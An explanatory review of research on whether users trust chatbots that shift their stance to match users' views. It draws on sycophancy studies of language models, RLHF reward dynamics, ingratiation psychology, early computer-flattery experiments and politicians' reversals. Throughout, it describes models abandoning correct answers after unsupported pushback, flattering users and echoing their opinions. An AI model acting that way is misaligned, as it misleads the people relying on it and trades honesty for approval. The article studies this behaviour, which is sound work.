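# Do people trust a chatbot more or less when it changes its position to match theirs?

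## What it means for a chatbot to change its position, and what counts as trust

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that learn to produce text from very large amounts of it. Users often disagree with a chatbot's answers, and the chatbot can then keep its position or move towards theirs. Either habit can do harm, since a chatbot that never changes its position ignores good corrections, and one that always does only repeats users' opinions back to them. Psychologists and computer scientists study which behaviour people trust more, and whether that trust is justified. The issue gained wider public attention in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that it described as "overly flattering or agreeable".

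Suppose a woman asks a chatbot about driverless cars. It answers that they might prevent many of the crashes that tired or drunk drivers cause, but that their software can fail or be hacked. She replies that she finds them dangerous and does not want them on her street, but gives no new information. The chatbot could acknowledge the risk of failure and repeat that the cars might prevent crashes. Or it could agree that the cars are dangerous, add two more ways they can fail, and say nothing more about the crashes they might prevent.

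A stance is the position a speaker takes on a question, and the chatbot's opening stance here is a balance of arguments. If it repeats that balance whatever she thinks, its stance is consistent. If it drops the arguments she dislikes, it shows stance adaptation, which means moving its stated position towards the user's during the conversation. Tone is how something is said, and it is separate from stance. Either reply could compliment her thoughtfulness or be dry. Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, designed an experiment on driverless cars around this distinction.

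Her reply is pushback, which means any disagreement with or doubt about an answer, with or without a reason. *Not One Belief* (2026) separates users who only tell a model that it is wrong from users who supply another answer. In its experiments, merely telling models they were wrong made them abandon correct answers but did not make them fix wrong ones. Any change of position after pushback is yielding. Yielding is a warranted revision when new evidence or a good argument justifies it. For example, a shift towards her view would have been warranted if she had cited a crash investigation that the first answer overlooked. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) adds that the justification depends on the support available when the model changed its answer, not on whether the new answer turned out to be true. This is because an unsupported claim can happen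 to be correct and credible evidence can be misleading.

Sycophancy is agreeing with, validating or flattering a user beyond what the evidence supports. It does not require a false statement. Everything in the one-sided reply about driverless cars may be true, in which case the fault is in what it leaves out. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) similarly does not count warmth, politeness or genuine agreement on their own, and applies the label when a chatbot affirms the user instead of exercising independent judgement or making a correction the user needed.

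### Four contrasts that studies often run together

Many relevant experiments compare something slightly different from the two replies above, which limits what their results can show.

A chatbot can also agree from the start. If it had opened by calling driverless cars dangerous, the woman would have had no earlier statement to hold against it. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) summarises work on gun control in which Rathje and colleagues instructed one chatbot to validate whatever the person already believed. Such a study shows how people respond to agreement, but we should be cautious about applying its results to a chatbot that visibly gives up a position, because seeing the change might make a user suspect that it is trying to please.

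The effect of agreement on trust also depends on which chatbot the agreeing one is compared with. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 83 people discuss a social issue with a chatbot that supported their views, opposed them or presented both sides. Constant opposition tended to lower people's trust in the chatbot. A study that compared only a supporter with an opponent could therefore find more trust in the supporter merely because opposition had lowered trust in the other chatbot. Showing whether agreement itself raises trust requires a balanced chatbot. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) use a neutral chatbot as the main comparison because active challenge may have effects of its own. They add a challenging chatbot in two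 of their studies and give all the chatbots identical instructions on tone. The consistent chatbot in Sun and Wang's experiment is also balanced and does not argue against the user.

A chatbot can also change its position with or without a reason. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) introduced the standard test of changing without a reason in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, where they answered a model's reply with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The message contains no evidence that could justify a switch. In the experiment behind *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), by contrast, some people saw a chatbot correct its own misinformation, and others learned of the error from a web page or an expert. Several people in the self-correction group wrote that the correction made the chatbot seem more honest, while people in the other groups described lasting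 damage to their trust. Because the chatbot moved towards the truth rather than a user's opinion, the experiment is poor evidence about stance adaptation, but it is good evidence that a change does not always reduce trust.

A user can in principle look up the answer to a question of fact, such as how many crashes a fleet of driverless cars had last year. A question of opinion, such as whether a city should allow the cars, cannot be settled that way because the answer depends partly on how much risk the city's people will accept. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* that people now bring chatbots relationship problems and moral dilemmas, which have no answer key. Researchers then need another standard, so some use the answers that people give to the same question, and others calculate how far a rational listener would have changed position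 on the same evidence.

### Kinds of trust

Cognitive trust is the belief that a source is competent and reliable. Sun and Wang measured it by having people rate the chatbot between pairs of words such as "unreliable" and "reliable", or "inexpert" and "expert". Affective trust is based on feeling cared for or attached. Their questions about it included whether the user would feel a personal loss if they could no longer use the chatbot. They separately measured willingness to use the chatbot again, with statements about continuing to use it and recommending it to others.

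All three are measured by questionnaire, whereas reliance is behaviour. A person relies on a source when they act on its answers, for instance by dropping their own answer in favour of the chatbot's. Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable the source is, so a person trusts a source that is usually right much more than one that is often wrong. Whether high trust is good or bad therefore depends on the source's reliability.

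Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that these can differ in the same person. In one of their experiments, 128 psychology students each had five short conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 about puzzles in physics, logic and probability. The researchers randomly assigned each student to one of three versions of the assistant, so the groups should not have differed systematically in anything else. In the first four conversations, one version always argued for the right answer, one always argued for the wrong answer, and one was right half the time. Nobody told the students which answers were right. In the fifth conversation, the assistant always disagreed with the student, and the researchers counted how many students switched to its answer.

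The switching rate was 90% among students whose assistant had been right every time and 89% among those whose assistant had been wrong every time. In the questionnaire afterwards, the second group did rate their assistant as wrong more often (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), so they had noticed something, but it made no difference to whether they switched. A researcher who used only the questionnaire would therefore have reported some calibration, although the switching rates showed none.

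Students had been unsure of their answer to the fifth puzzle, which makes anyone easier to persuade. But when Jones and colleagues repeated the test with the correct answers that students had been surest of, the assistant with the bad record still persuaded at least as many as the one with the good record (48% against 38%, a difference that chance could explain). Learning the right answer after each conversation helped, but calibration was still only partial. In that version of the first experiment, 95% followed the accurate assistant and 61% the inaccurate one. The assistant in these experiments argued for positions that the researchers had assigned and never yielded, so the results bear on how to measure trust but not on whether a chatbot earns it by changing its position.

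### Why language models tend to agree

Developers train most chatbots partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and a second program, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Developers then adjust the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters tend to prefer answers that agree with the user, the reward model learns that preference and training passes it on to the chatbot. Sharma and colleagues found this preference in 15,000 pairs of answers from ratings that Anthropic had collected. Matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred, although people also favoured truthful answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) considers two possible reasons for the preference, which are that raters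 may find agreement kinder or may share the user's mistake.

The three researchers also show how a modest lean towards agreement can grow during training. In an idealised version of the process, training multiplies the probability of each possible answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward score and β is the strength of the training, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. If a model is equally likely to agree with a mistaken user or to correct them, and agreement scores one point higher, the chance of agreement rises from 50% to about 73% with β at 1, and to about 88% with β at 2. If correction scores higher, agreement becomes less likely. When the researchers tested public reward models on questions where the user had suggested or defended a wrong answer, correction got the higher average score on most questions, but agreement did on roughly 30 to 40% of them.

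Approval may not fully explain why models agree with users. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad took questions that four recent models answered correctly, added a claim in favour of a wrong answer, and varied the claim's apparent source. The models followed the claim more often when it seemed to come from a credible source, such as an expert or a reference work, than when it came from the user. It didn't matter much whether the model's instructions stated that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The researchers conclude that models give too much weight to claims in the conversation generally, including the user's. But approval may still play a part, because an unsupported claim from the user influenced the models more than the same claim from a neutral third party, and a habit of agreeing learned in training could well persist when there is no user to please.

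### One word for several behaviours

Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, reviewed 70 papers and found that the papers used "sycophancy" to mean quite different things. They sort these by whether the chatbot goes along with the user's position or flatters and comforts the user as a person, and by whether it does so openly or through framing, omission and tone. They further divide positions into verifiable and subjective ones, and responses to the person into those about traits and those about emotions, which gives eight categories. Of the 70 papers, 44 study open agreement with a user's factual error. The one-sided reply about driverless cars would fall into two other categories, because it openly adopts the user's opinion (30 papers) and leaves out the arguments on the other side (16 papers).

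The same team asked 106 researchers to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). The table gives some of the ratings. The spread is the standard deviation, which is larger when the researchers disagreed more.

| Behaviour of the chatbot | Average rating | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Changes from a correct to an incorrect position after pushback | +2.1 | 1.4 |
| Gives unwarranted praise | +1.7 | 1.3 |
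| Shifts to match the user's stance on a personal conflict | +1.3 | 1.3 |
| Uses deferential language | +0.2 | 1.4 |
| Changes from an incorrect to a correct position after pushback | −0.1 | 1.8 |
| Presents balanced information whatever the user's opinion | −1.1 | 2.1 |

About 94% of the experts agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, but they did not agree on what it is. Agreement between individual experts' ratings was low, at 0.18 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, and would still be low at the top of the 95% confidence interval (0.12 to 0.31).

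The row on moving from a wrong answer to a right one matters most for the question of trust. Its average rating is close to neutral and the ratings vary widely, so the experts did not agree on whether accepting a correction counts as sycophancy. Researchers who measure sycophancy also use its terms differently. Iyer explains that Fanous and colleagues, who built the SycEval test in 2025, count a change towards a user's correct answer as "progressive" sycophancy, whereas Ye and colleagues define the same term as agreement with an incorrect rebuttal. Test results differ too. SycEval ranked Google's Gemini the most sycophantic of the models it covered, but Gemini ranked as the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which tests how far models validate people who ask for personal advice.

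People outside the field also distinguish between several behaviours. Rehani and colleagues had 877 people read conversations between a user and a chatbot and rate the chatbot's behaviour. The ratings fell into three groups: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Readers viewed excited chatbots favourably and obsequious ones unfavourably, with mixed results for uncritical agreement. The questions about agreement covered whether the chatbot supported the user's viewpoint, disagreed with it or questioned its assumptions, but not whether it had held a different position a moment before.

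## How people judge those who agree with them to be liked

Social psychologists were studying agreement decades before people could ask chatbots for opinions. Their experiments mostly measured liking, which is closer to affective trust than to cognitive trust, and mostly compared reactions to people who agreed and people who disagreed. The experiments are still relevant to chatbots because they suggest why people like agreement and what makes them suspicious of it.

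### Why agreement pleases

In the 1960s the American psychologist Donn Byrne studied attraction with the "bogus stranger" technique. Each participant filled in a questionnaire about their attitudes and later read one that a stranger had supposedly completed. The researchers had in fact completed it themselves, so that it matched the participant's answers on a chosen share of the questions. Participants then rated how much they would like the stranger and enjoy working with them. The Association for Psychological Science's *Remembering Donn Byrne* gives the resulting "law of attraction" as

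Y = 5.44X + 6.62

where X is the proportion of attitudes that the two people share and Y is attraction on a scale from 2 to 14. A stranger who shares none of the participant's attitudes therefore scores about 6.6, one who shares half of them scores 9.3, and one who shares them all scores 12.1. The midpoint of the scale is 8, so people were roughly neutral towards a stranger who agreed with them on a quarter of the questions.

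The effect occurs even when people never meet the stranger. In *Predicting interpersonal attraction toward strangers presented in three different stimulus modes* (1966), participants learned 12 of a stranger's opinions from a colour film, a tape recording or a written questionnaire. Attraction rose with the share of similar attitudes in all three formats, with no significant difference between them, and the fitted line (Y = 6.74X + 5.06) was close to the earlier one. People can evidently come to like someone from written opinions alone, which are often all a chatbot's user has to judge it by.

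Byrne's equation doesn't show whether agreement attracts people or disagreement repels them, because it doesn't predict how much people will like a stranger whose opinions they don't know. If the effect comes mostly from disliking those who disagree, a neutral source might be liked about as much as an agreeing one. The strangers had supposedly answered without seeing the participant's questionnaire, so participants had no reason to think the strangers were agreeing to please them.

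One explanation for the result is that we expect people who agree with us to think well of us. *Implied Evaluation as a Mediator of the Attitude Similarity-Attraction Relationship* (Condon, 1977) tested this with the same kind of imaginary stranger and found that the implied good opinion accounted for the link between similarity and attraction. An experiment by Singh also supports this explanation. Thirty people read about four strangers, who shared either all or none of the reader's attitudes and had judged the reader either favourably or unfavourably. The stranger's judgement affected attraction more than shared attitudes did. Condon objected to earlier designs that treated the two as separate influences, since agreement already implies a favourable judgement, and the objection seems to apply to Singh's design too. But on either account, much of what people enjoy about agreement is feeling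 well thought of. A chatbot could produce that feeling through a complimentary tone without changing its position.

### When agreement looks like a tactic

Opinion conformity means expressing agreement with another person's views, especially in order to be liked. It is a form of ingratiation, which is anything people do to make themselves more likeable, including giving compliments and doing favours. Edward Jones, whose 1964 book *Ingratiation* established the subject, noted that people usually do it because they want something, such as a raise or a good grade. The encyclopedia entry *Ingratiation*, by the social psychologist Roos Vonk, defines it by its motive. Helping a friend to study is ingratiation only if you have an ulterior motive, such as hoping to borrow the friend's car afterwards.

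People have the most reason to agree with someone who controls something they want, but onlookers notice that dependence and suspect an ulterior motive. An employee's agreement is therefore least convincing when the listener is the boss who decides on promotions. Jones, Jones and Gergen tested this in *Some Conditions Affecting the Evaluation of a Conformist* (1963) by asking participants to judge a person who agreed closely with someone else's opinions. Participants judged the conformist less favourably when the conformist stood to gain from being liked. The agreement itself was no different, so the apparent reason for it lowered the rating.

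Vonk (1998), in *The slime effect*, found that likeable behaviour can make a person less liked in some contexts. Participants read about someone who was pleasant to superiors and unpleasant to subordinates, and judged them extremely dislikeable and slimy. The pleasantness towards superiors made participants suspect an ulterior motive, and the unpleasantness towards subordinates then confirmed the suspicion. In another of the five experiments, participants came to believe that a person had been more likeable towards superiors than the descriptions supported, so people seem to know this pattern well enough to see it where it is absent.

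Suspicion does not usually cancel the benefit of ingratiation. In a meta-analysis, *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations*, Gordon (1996) found that ingratiation had a small positive effect on how people rated the ingratiator's performance and a significantly stronger one on how much they liked the ingratiator. The difference matters for chatbots because ratings of performance are closer to cognitive trust than liking is. If the same pattern holds for chatbots, agreement should make a chatbot more likeable without making it seem much more competent.

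A forum post, *Political Skills which Increase Income*, gives some of Gordon's figures, which come from 69 studies. They are standardised differences, so a value of 1 would mean that ingratiation raised the average rating by one standard deviation. Flattery had an effect of 0.31 and opinion conformity 0.23, while doing favours had almost no effect (0.05). Changing one's stated beliefs therefore gives a modest advantage. If ratings follow a bell curve, about 59% of ratings of a conformist would be above the average rating of someone who did not conform, compared with 50% if conforming made no difference.

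In field studies, unlike in the laboratory, the average effect of ingratiation was negative, according to the post. Its author explains in a reply to a reader that the setting no longer predicted the size of the effect once Gordon accounted for how obvious the ingratiation was. Colleagues who see each other daily may be better at spotting it than strangers in a short experiment. This is a reason for caution about single-session studies of chatbots, since someone who uses a chatbot every day has far more chances to notice that it always changes its position to match theirs.

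### Why the people being flattered are less suspicious

According to Vonk's encyclopedia entry, onlookers are quick to notice ingratiation, but the people it is aimed at often don't. Jones called this an "autistic conspiracy", in which the flatterer gets what they want, the target enjoys the praise, and neither is motivated to look at the exchange critically. The flatterer may not even realize they are being insincere.

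Several things could explain the gap between targets and onlookers. A target might be too busy with the conversation to think about motives, or might assume that most people are sincere. Vonk's own explanation, in *Self-Serving Interpretations of Flattery* (2002), is that people want to believe good things about themselves. *Too Naïve to Lead* (Rogers, Sezer and Klein, 2023) summarises this research and adds that praise tends to fit the favourable picture people already have of themselves, so they see little reason to examine it. Onlookers don't get the pleasure of being praised, and they look for what the flatterer wants.

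In 13 studies with 4,612 participants, Rogers and colleagues found that people who saw a leader grant favours to a flatterer often concluded that the leader had naively fallen for the flattery. They then rated the leader as less competent and the organisation as less fair. The researchers suggest that onlookers expect a capable leader to be as sceptical as they are, so they take the favour as a sign that the leader missed the flatterer's motive. Ratings of the leader's warmth were more mixed, and a leader the onlookers did not know could even gain from seeming generous.

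In the study by Rehani and colleagues, the 877 people who took an unfavourable view of obsequious chatbots were onlookers reading conversations. People who receive the compliments themselves may well be more forgiving. An experiment on whether users trust a chatbot that adapts to them therefore has to put participants in the conversation and have them state their own views.

People don't always believe flattery aimed at them. *Insincere Flattery Actually Works*, according to its abstract as quoted in the blog post *Does insincere flattery work?*, examined compliments from marketers with an obvious reason to give them. People consciously discounted the compliments, but their first favourable reaction persisted alongside the more sceptical judgement and had more influence on what followed. A questionnaire that asks for a considered opinion could therefore understate the effect of flattery on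 behaviour. *Poisoned Praise* examines whether powerful people discount praise more than others do and think worse of subordinates who offer it. Chatbot users give the orders, so they might respond to praise more like bosses than equals.

### People who come to like us

All of these studies concern people whose attitude stays much the same. For attitudes that change, Elliot Aronson and Darwyn Linder (1965) proposed the gain-loss hypothesis, which is that a change in how someone treats us affects us more than the same treatment throughout. If so, we should prefer a person who comes to like us over one who always did, and dislike a person who turns against us more than one who was always critical.

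In their experiment, women students had a series of short conversations with another woman, who was secretly working with the researchers. After each conversation, the student overheard the woman's opinion of her. On a scale from −10 to +10, the students rated the woman 7.67 when she began critically and became favourable, and 6.42 when she was favourable throughout. They rated her 2.52 when she was critical throughout and 0.87 when she began favourably and became critical, but chance could explain the difference between these two ratings.

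Aronson and Linder considered several reasons for the preference. Criticism may create discomfort that later praise relieves, which makes the praise more welcome. A person who starts out critical may also seem more discerning, because they clearly don't approve of everyone. The second reason is relevant to a chatbot that changes its stance. A user who thinks they convinced it with a good argument might value its agreement more than if it had agreed from the start, but they would have no reason to regard it as discerning if they thought it gave way to please them.

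Some later attempts to reproduce the result with people found the same preference for the person who changed, but in others people liked whoever had praised them most. The hypothesis is therefore worth testing on chatbots, but it would be a mistake to assume that people generally prefer someone who comes to agree with them over someone who agreed all along. Also, the woman in the original experiment changed her opinion of the student, whereas a chatbot that stops defending driverless cars changes its position on an outside question.

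### How people responded to early computers

Applying any of this to machines assumes that people respond to computers somewhat as they respond to each other. Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues at Stanford University developed this idea, called "computers are social actors", in the 1990s. They repeated experiments on how people treat each other, with a computer in place of one of the people. Miura and Nittono describe one such experiment from 1994 in *Effects of a computer's messages on the user's feeling and action selection*. A computer taught people some trivia, tested them and then praised its own performance. People who evaluated it on that same computer rated it as friendlier and more competent than did people who answered on another computer or on paper. They were apparently being polite to it, as they would be to someone who asked for their opinion face to face.

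Moon and Nass (1996) used the same approach to test the gain-loss hypothesis in *Adaptive Agents and Personality Change*. They recruited 44 people with dominant personalities and 44 with submissive ones, and had each complete two rounds of a task with a text-based computer. The researchers made the computer's messages dominant or submissive by varying their wording and the confidence they expressed. For some people, the style matched their own personality in both rounds, while for others it changed from different to similar, or the reverse. The table gives the average ratings afterwards.

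| Rating of the computer | Became similar | Similar throughout | Became dissimilar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social attraction | 6.06 | 5.12 | 5.91 |
| Intellectual attraction | 7.03 | 6.30 | 5.96 |
| Usefulness | 7.20 | 5.98 | 5.88 |
| Emotional satisfaction | 6.92 | 6.07 | 5.81 |

The computer that became similar scored significantly higher on all four measures than the one that was similar throughout. It also scored higher than the one that became dissimilar on every measure except social attraction. A preference for growing confidence would not explain these results, because the computer that became similar grew more confident in its messages to dominant users and less confident in its messages to submissive users.

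The other comparison in the table fits the theory less well. The theory predicts that a computer that moved away from the user's personality would score clearly lower than one that always matched it. But their scores were close on three measures, and the computer that moved away scored higher on social attraction. Moon and Nass did not report a test of this difference, and each average comes from only about 22 people. People may have found any change more engaging than two rounds of the same style.

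Most importantly for chatbots, the computer changed its personality and not its opinion, so nobody saw it take back a statement. It showed dominance through its wording, which makes the experiment closer to a test of adapting tone than of adapting stance. Moon and Nass also did not ask about trust. Their ratings of usefulness and intellectual attraction are the nearest equivalents to cognitive trust, and they did not measure whether people followed the computer's advice.

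#### Flattering computers

Fogg and Nass (1997) tested flattery with a guessing game. As Miura and Nittono describe it, people thought of an animal and the computer tried to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. When it failed, the person typed in a new question to improve its guessing, and the computer either praised the question or did not. The researchers told some people that the praise reflected the quality of their suggestion and others that it had no basis. Both groups were in a better mood, liked the computer more and rated its performance more highly than people who received no praise, and the effects did not differ between the two groups.

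This is strong evidence that people can enjoy flattery they know is empty, at least from a machine. But it shows only that people respond better to compliments than to none. The computer expressed no view on anything the user cared about, so it had no position to change.

Later experiments found weaker effects, especially on behaviour. Miura and Nittono describe an experiment by Lee (2008) in which an animated character asked people multiple-choice questions, with or without flattery, and sometimes suggested that their answer was wrong. Flattery led people to rate the computer as more likeable and trustworthy, but not to accept more of its suggestions. Johnson, Gardner and Wiles (2004) repeated Fogg and Nass's guessing game and found that flattery improved experienced computer users' mood and their ratings of the computer's performance, but did not make them like it more.

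Miura and Nittono then ran two experiments of their own at Hiroshima University, and added a computer that criticised the user. In the first, 72 students answered 25 trivia questions with two possible answers each. The computer marked 18 of the answers and, depending on the group, added praise, criticism or nothing. For the other seven, it suggested that the student had chosen wrongly and asked them to think again.

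Praise did not make the computer more likeable. Its friendliness score was 4.0 on a seven-point scale, the same as the computer that added nothing. The praising computer scored significantly lower (3.5 against 4.1) on questions about how responsible, careful and sensible it seemed, which together are close to a measure of cognitive trust. Students who received praise changed their answer on an average of 1.2 of the seven suggestions, compared with 2.1 for those who received no comment, though this difference could be due to chance. Some students wrote that the praise was hard to believe or made them angry, and the researchers suspect they took it as sarcasm.

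They therefore used simpler messages in the second experiment, which was based on Fogg and Nass's guessing game and included 50 students in the analysis. This time, students who received praise were calmer than the others. They still found the praising computer no more likeable than the one that said nothing (4.6 in both cases), but students who were criticised liked the computer significantly less (3.7). This resembles the study by Song and colleagues, in which opposition tended to lower trust. None of the messages significantly affected how much extra work the students agreed to do for the computer. The computer guessed correctly only about once in 24 attempts, so compliments may have had little chance of making it look good. The groups were also small, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

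It is also unclear how readily people treat computers as social partners. In *I'd Like to Introduce You to My Desktop*, Gerritsen, Gagnon and colleagues (2012) tried to repeat Fogg's finding that people return favours to a helpful computer. Their computer helped students with a survival puzzle, either well or badly, and then asked them to rank colours by brightness for as long as they liked. Among the 54 students analysed, those with the helpful computer did not do significantly more ranking. The researchers thought the idea might need updating for people who had grown up with computers. But the number of rankings varied so much between students that a study of this size could easily have missed a real effect.

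### What carries over to chatbots

Unlike an ingratiating employee, a chatbot has nothing to gain by agreeing with someone. Miura and Nittono avoided the word "flattery" for their messages because a computer has no intention of pleasing anyone. If people become suspicious mainly when they notice that the person agreeing with them depends on them, a chatbot's agreement should arouse less suspicion than a subordinate's. Users who see the chatbot as an impartial machine might give its agreement extra weight.

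The company that runs the chatbot benefits when people enjoy the product and return to it. A user who thinks about this may discount the chatbot's agreement as they would a salesperson's compliment. Experiments with people and early computers cannot show how many users do this in the middle of a conversation.

A chatbot's lack of a mind could also make its agreement less appealing. If we like people who agree with us because they seem to think well of us, then agreement should please us less from something we believe has no opinion of us. Fogg and Nass's results suggest that this belief matters less than one might expect, because people enjoyed praise even after learning that it had no basis. Chatbots also converse far more naturally than the programs of the 1990s, which could lead users to react to them more as they would to people.

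Stance adaptation also gives users a reason for suspicion that doesn't depend on motives. Byrne's strangers had answered their questionnaires in advance, whereas a chatbot that adapts has read the user's opinion first, and its earlier answer is usually still on the screen. None of the early computers visibly changed position in this way, so the closest comparison is with people who abandon a position they have already stated.

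## How people judge those who reverse a stated position

Most experiments on people who reverse a stated position are about politicians. Usually, all participants read about the same politician, and a randomly chosen group also reads that he used to hold the opposite view. If the groups then rate him differently, the reversal is the likely reason.

In an early experiment, Allgeier and colleagues (1979) found that people thought less of someone who had changed position, which they called the "waffle phenomenon". Robison (2016) reviewed this study and later ones in *The Role of Elite Accounts in Mitigating the Negative Effects of Repositioning*, and most found the same. Part of the disapproval comes from voters who liked the old position and have lost an ally. Robison says people also use consistency to judge how far they can trust a politician in future, since someone who has changed position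 once may do so again. The same worry could apply to a chatbot. If it defends driverless cars until a user objects, the user has learned that its next answer may also depend on who is asking.

### Disliking the change but liking the new position

A politician who moves to a voter's side gives the voter a reason to think less of him, because he changed, and a reason to think more of him, because he now agrees. If both affect the voter's rating, he will score lower than a politician who held the voter's view all along. He will score higher than a politician who still holds the opposite view if agreement matters more to the voter than consistency. The same reversal can therefore appear to hurt a politician in one study and help him in another, depending on the comparison.

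*When is Changing Policy Positions Costly for Politicians?* (Doherty, Dowling and Miller, 2016) reports two survey experiments that help to separate these effects. Participants read a short biography of an invented state representative, Mark Jones. In the first experiment, the biography gave his position on abortion, and some versions added that he had held the opposite position until the previous year or until 20 years earlier. Participants then said how likely they would be to vote for him, how they felt about him as a person and whether he was honest and trustworthy enough for Congress. The researchers combined these answers with two others into a single score, so the results measure general approval, of which trust is only a part.

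The penalty for changing position was smaller when the change had happened 20 years earlier. It also varied by issue in the second experiment, where Jones had changed his mind in the past year about abortion, the retirement age, nuclear power stations or sending troops to fight Islamic State. The most recent reversals that participants read about in these experiments happened "last year". A chatbot reverses its position seconds after its first answer, so too little time passes to reduce the penalty.

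Doherty and colleagues also compared a Jones who had switched to the participant's view with a Jones who had consistently disagreed. On abortion and on fighting Islamic State, people clearly preferred the one who had switched. The result for nuclear power pointed the same way but narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the difference on the retirement age could easily be due to chance. So the benefit of agreeing outweighed the penalty for changing on at least two of the four issues. According to Robison, earlier studies found that even voters who gained from a reversal tended to rate the politician lower for it, though the drop was smaller than among voters who lost. These findings are compatible if the voters who gained would have preferred a politician who had agreed with them from the start.

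It is less clear whether c and g are separate amounts that can be added. Voters might value agreement less from a politician who has just changed position, because they doubt he means it. Or they might forgive the change more readily when they like the new position. The researchers found no sign that the penalty depended on whether the participant agreed with the new position, but they point out that these two tendencies could have cancelled out.

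A politician takes one position in front of the whole electorate, so changing it is risky. Doherty and colleagues estimate that if the public were evenly divided over a new position on abortion, adopting it would lower the politician's average rating by 0.229 points on their scale. The penalty would almost disappear if 40% of people strongly supported the new position, 40% opposed it only somewhat and the rest had no preference. Voters with no preference hurt the politician because they notice the change and get nothing they wanted from it. A chatbot avoids this problem because it can agree with each user in a separate conversation, where nobody who disagrees sees it.

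A chatbot, however, may have less to gain than a politician from changing its position. The consistent politicians in these comparisons opposed the participant outright, whereas a consistent chatbot may keep presenting both sides, as the one in Sun and Wang's experiment did. Its user would already hear some arguments they like, so a switch to full agreement should please them less than winning over an opponent would, even though the change is just as visible.

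### Moral positions and good explanations

Reversals seem to be especially damaging for leaders who first argued on moral grounds. Kreps and colleagues (2017) asked people about politicians who had changed their minds on the death penalty or same-sex marriage after defending their original position on moral or practical grounds. Adams, who described the work for the University of Utah, reports that people saw the leaders who had made a moral argument as hypocrites, even when they agreed with the new position. People also thought these leaders less effective and less worthy of support.

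The likely reason is that people regard a moral stance as a commitment. A leader who takes one seems more authentic and inspiring at first, and so has more to lose by reversing it. This suggests that the wording of a chatbot's first answer matters. If a chatbot tells a user that testing driverless cars on public streets is wrong, then backs down when she disagrees, it may lose more trust than if it had only said that the tests have drawbacks. But the study is about leaders, whom people expect to have convictions, and many users may not expect a chatbot to have any.

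Kreps and colleagues found that people were less critical of leaders who changed their position if the leaders attributed the change to a transformative personal experience. Citing circumstances outside their control also reduced criticism, but by less. A chatbot can't honestly claim to have had a transformative experience in the middle of a conversation, but it can give a reason for changing its position.

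Robison tested the effect of giving reasons for a switch in two experiments. In one, 1,550 American adults read about an unnamed candidate's record on the Dream Act, an immigration bill. Candidates who had switched sides either gave no explanation, appealed to fairness or weighed up the bill's likely consequences. In the other, 1,078 people read about a member of Congress who had switched sides on a patent bill and either gave no explanation, cited new information or appealed to conscience. Robison did not tell readers which side the member had ended up on, so they could not react to the new position itself.

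Switching without an explanation lowered people's ratings of politicians, and a satisfactory explanation prevented most or all of the drop. Robison's results suggest that explanations worked mainly by persuading some people that the new position was right. An explanation can also change what people think the motive was, for instance by making a switch look like an attempt to find good policy instead of to win votes. Robison describes a related experiment by Levendusky and Horowitz (2012) about a fictional president who backed down from a commitment to enter a foreign conflict. People rated him below a consistent president unless he said that new information had changed his mind.

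A chatbot that answers an objection with "You're right" and then repeats the user's opinion hasn't explained why it changed its position. If people judge chatbots as they judge politicians, that chatbot should lose more trust than one that explains what changed its answer. But a good explanation doesn't show that the change was warranted, because a language model can write a plausible justification for almost any position. The people in Robison's experiments were responding to how satisfactory the explanation seemed, and they had no way to check whether it was the real reason.

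### Backing down when the evidence is against you

The politicians in most of these studies had not been shown to be wrong. *The Self-presentational Consequences of Upholding One's Stance in Spite of the Evidence* (John, Jeong and colleagues, 2019) found that people make a bad impression when they refuse to change their position after being shown to be wrong.

The research began with a real competition in which 84 start-up founders presented their businesses to a panel of investors. Each founder then answered questions for two minutes, and the investors sometimes challenged what the founder had said. Only 20 founders backed down. One had planned to sell insoles for other companies' shoes, but conceded that making whole shoes might be better after an investor said the design suited whole shoes. Another had been selling only through Amazon and agreed to open a website too.

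Twenty-two founders advanced to the final. The odds of advancing were 5.87 times as high for those who backed down, though their chance of advancing was only about three times as high. The reported figures work out to 11 of the 20 founders who backed down (55%) and 11 of the 64 who did not back down (17%). This doesn't prove that backing down helped. Founders with strong businesses may find it easier to concede a point, and the investors may have advanced them because of their businesses.

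John and colleagues ran an experiment in which 311 online participants imagined that they were investors. Participants read about a founder who had left labour costs out of his profit forecast, so the true profits would be 5% lower. When a moderator pointed out the mistake, the founder either corrected the forecast or insisted that it was right. The researchers randomly chose which version each participant read. On seven-point scales, participants rated the founder who corrected the forecast as more intelligent (5.13 against 3.97) but less confident (4.50 against 5.65). They were also more willing to let him advance (4.95 against 3.45), and their view of his intelligence influenced this decision more than their view of his confidence.

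Harvard University investigated one of this paper's four authors, Francesca Gino, for 18 months over alleged misconduct and asked journals to retract four of her other papers over concerns about data tampering, according to *About 'Many Co-Authors'* by Bazerman, Minson and colleagues. Gino has denied wrongdoing. On Many Co-Authors, a website that records who handled the data in Gino's papers, her three co-authors on this paper report that she did not collect the data for any of the three studies listed. However, the paper contains five studies, and the site has not vetted the co-authors' answers.

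#### When confidence matters more

A person who backs down looks less sure of themselves, and in some roles this counts against them. John and colleagues had 186 people choose between two job candidates who had both heard facts that contradicted their position in a debate. Only one had changed position. When the job was in engineering, 73% chose the candidate who had changed, compared with 49% when the job was motivational speaking.

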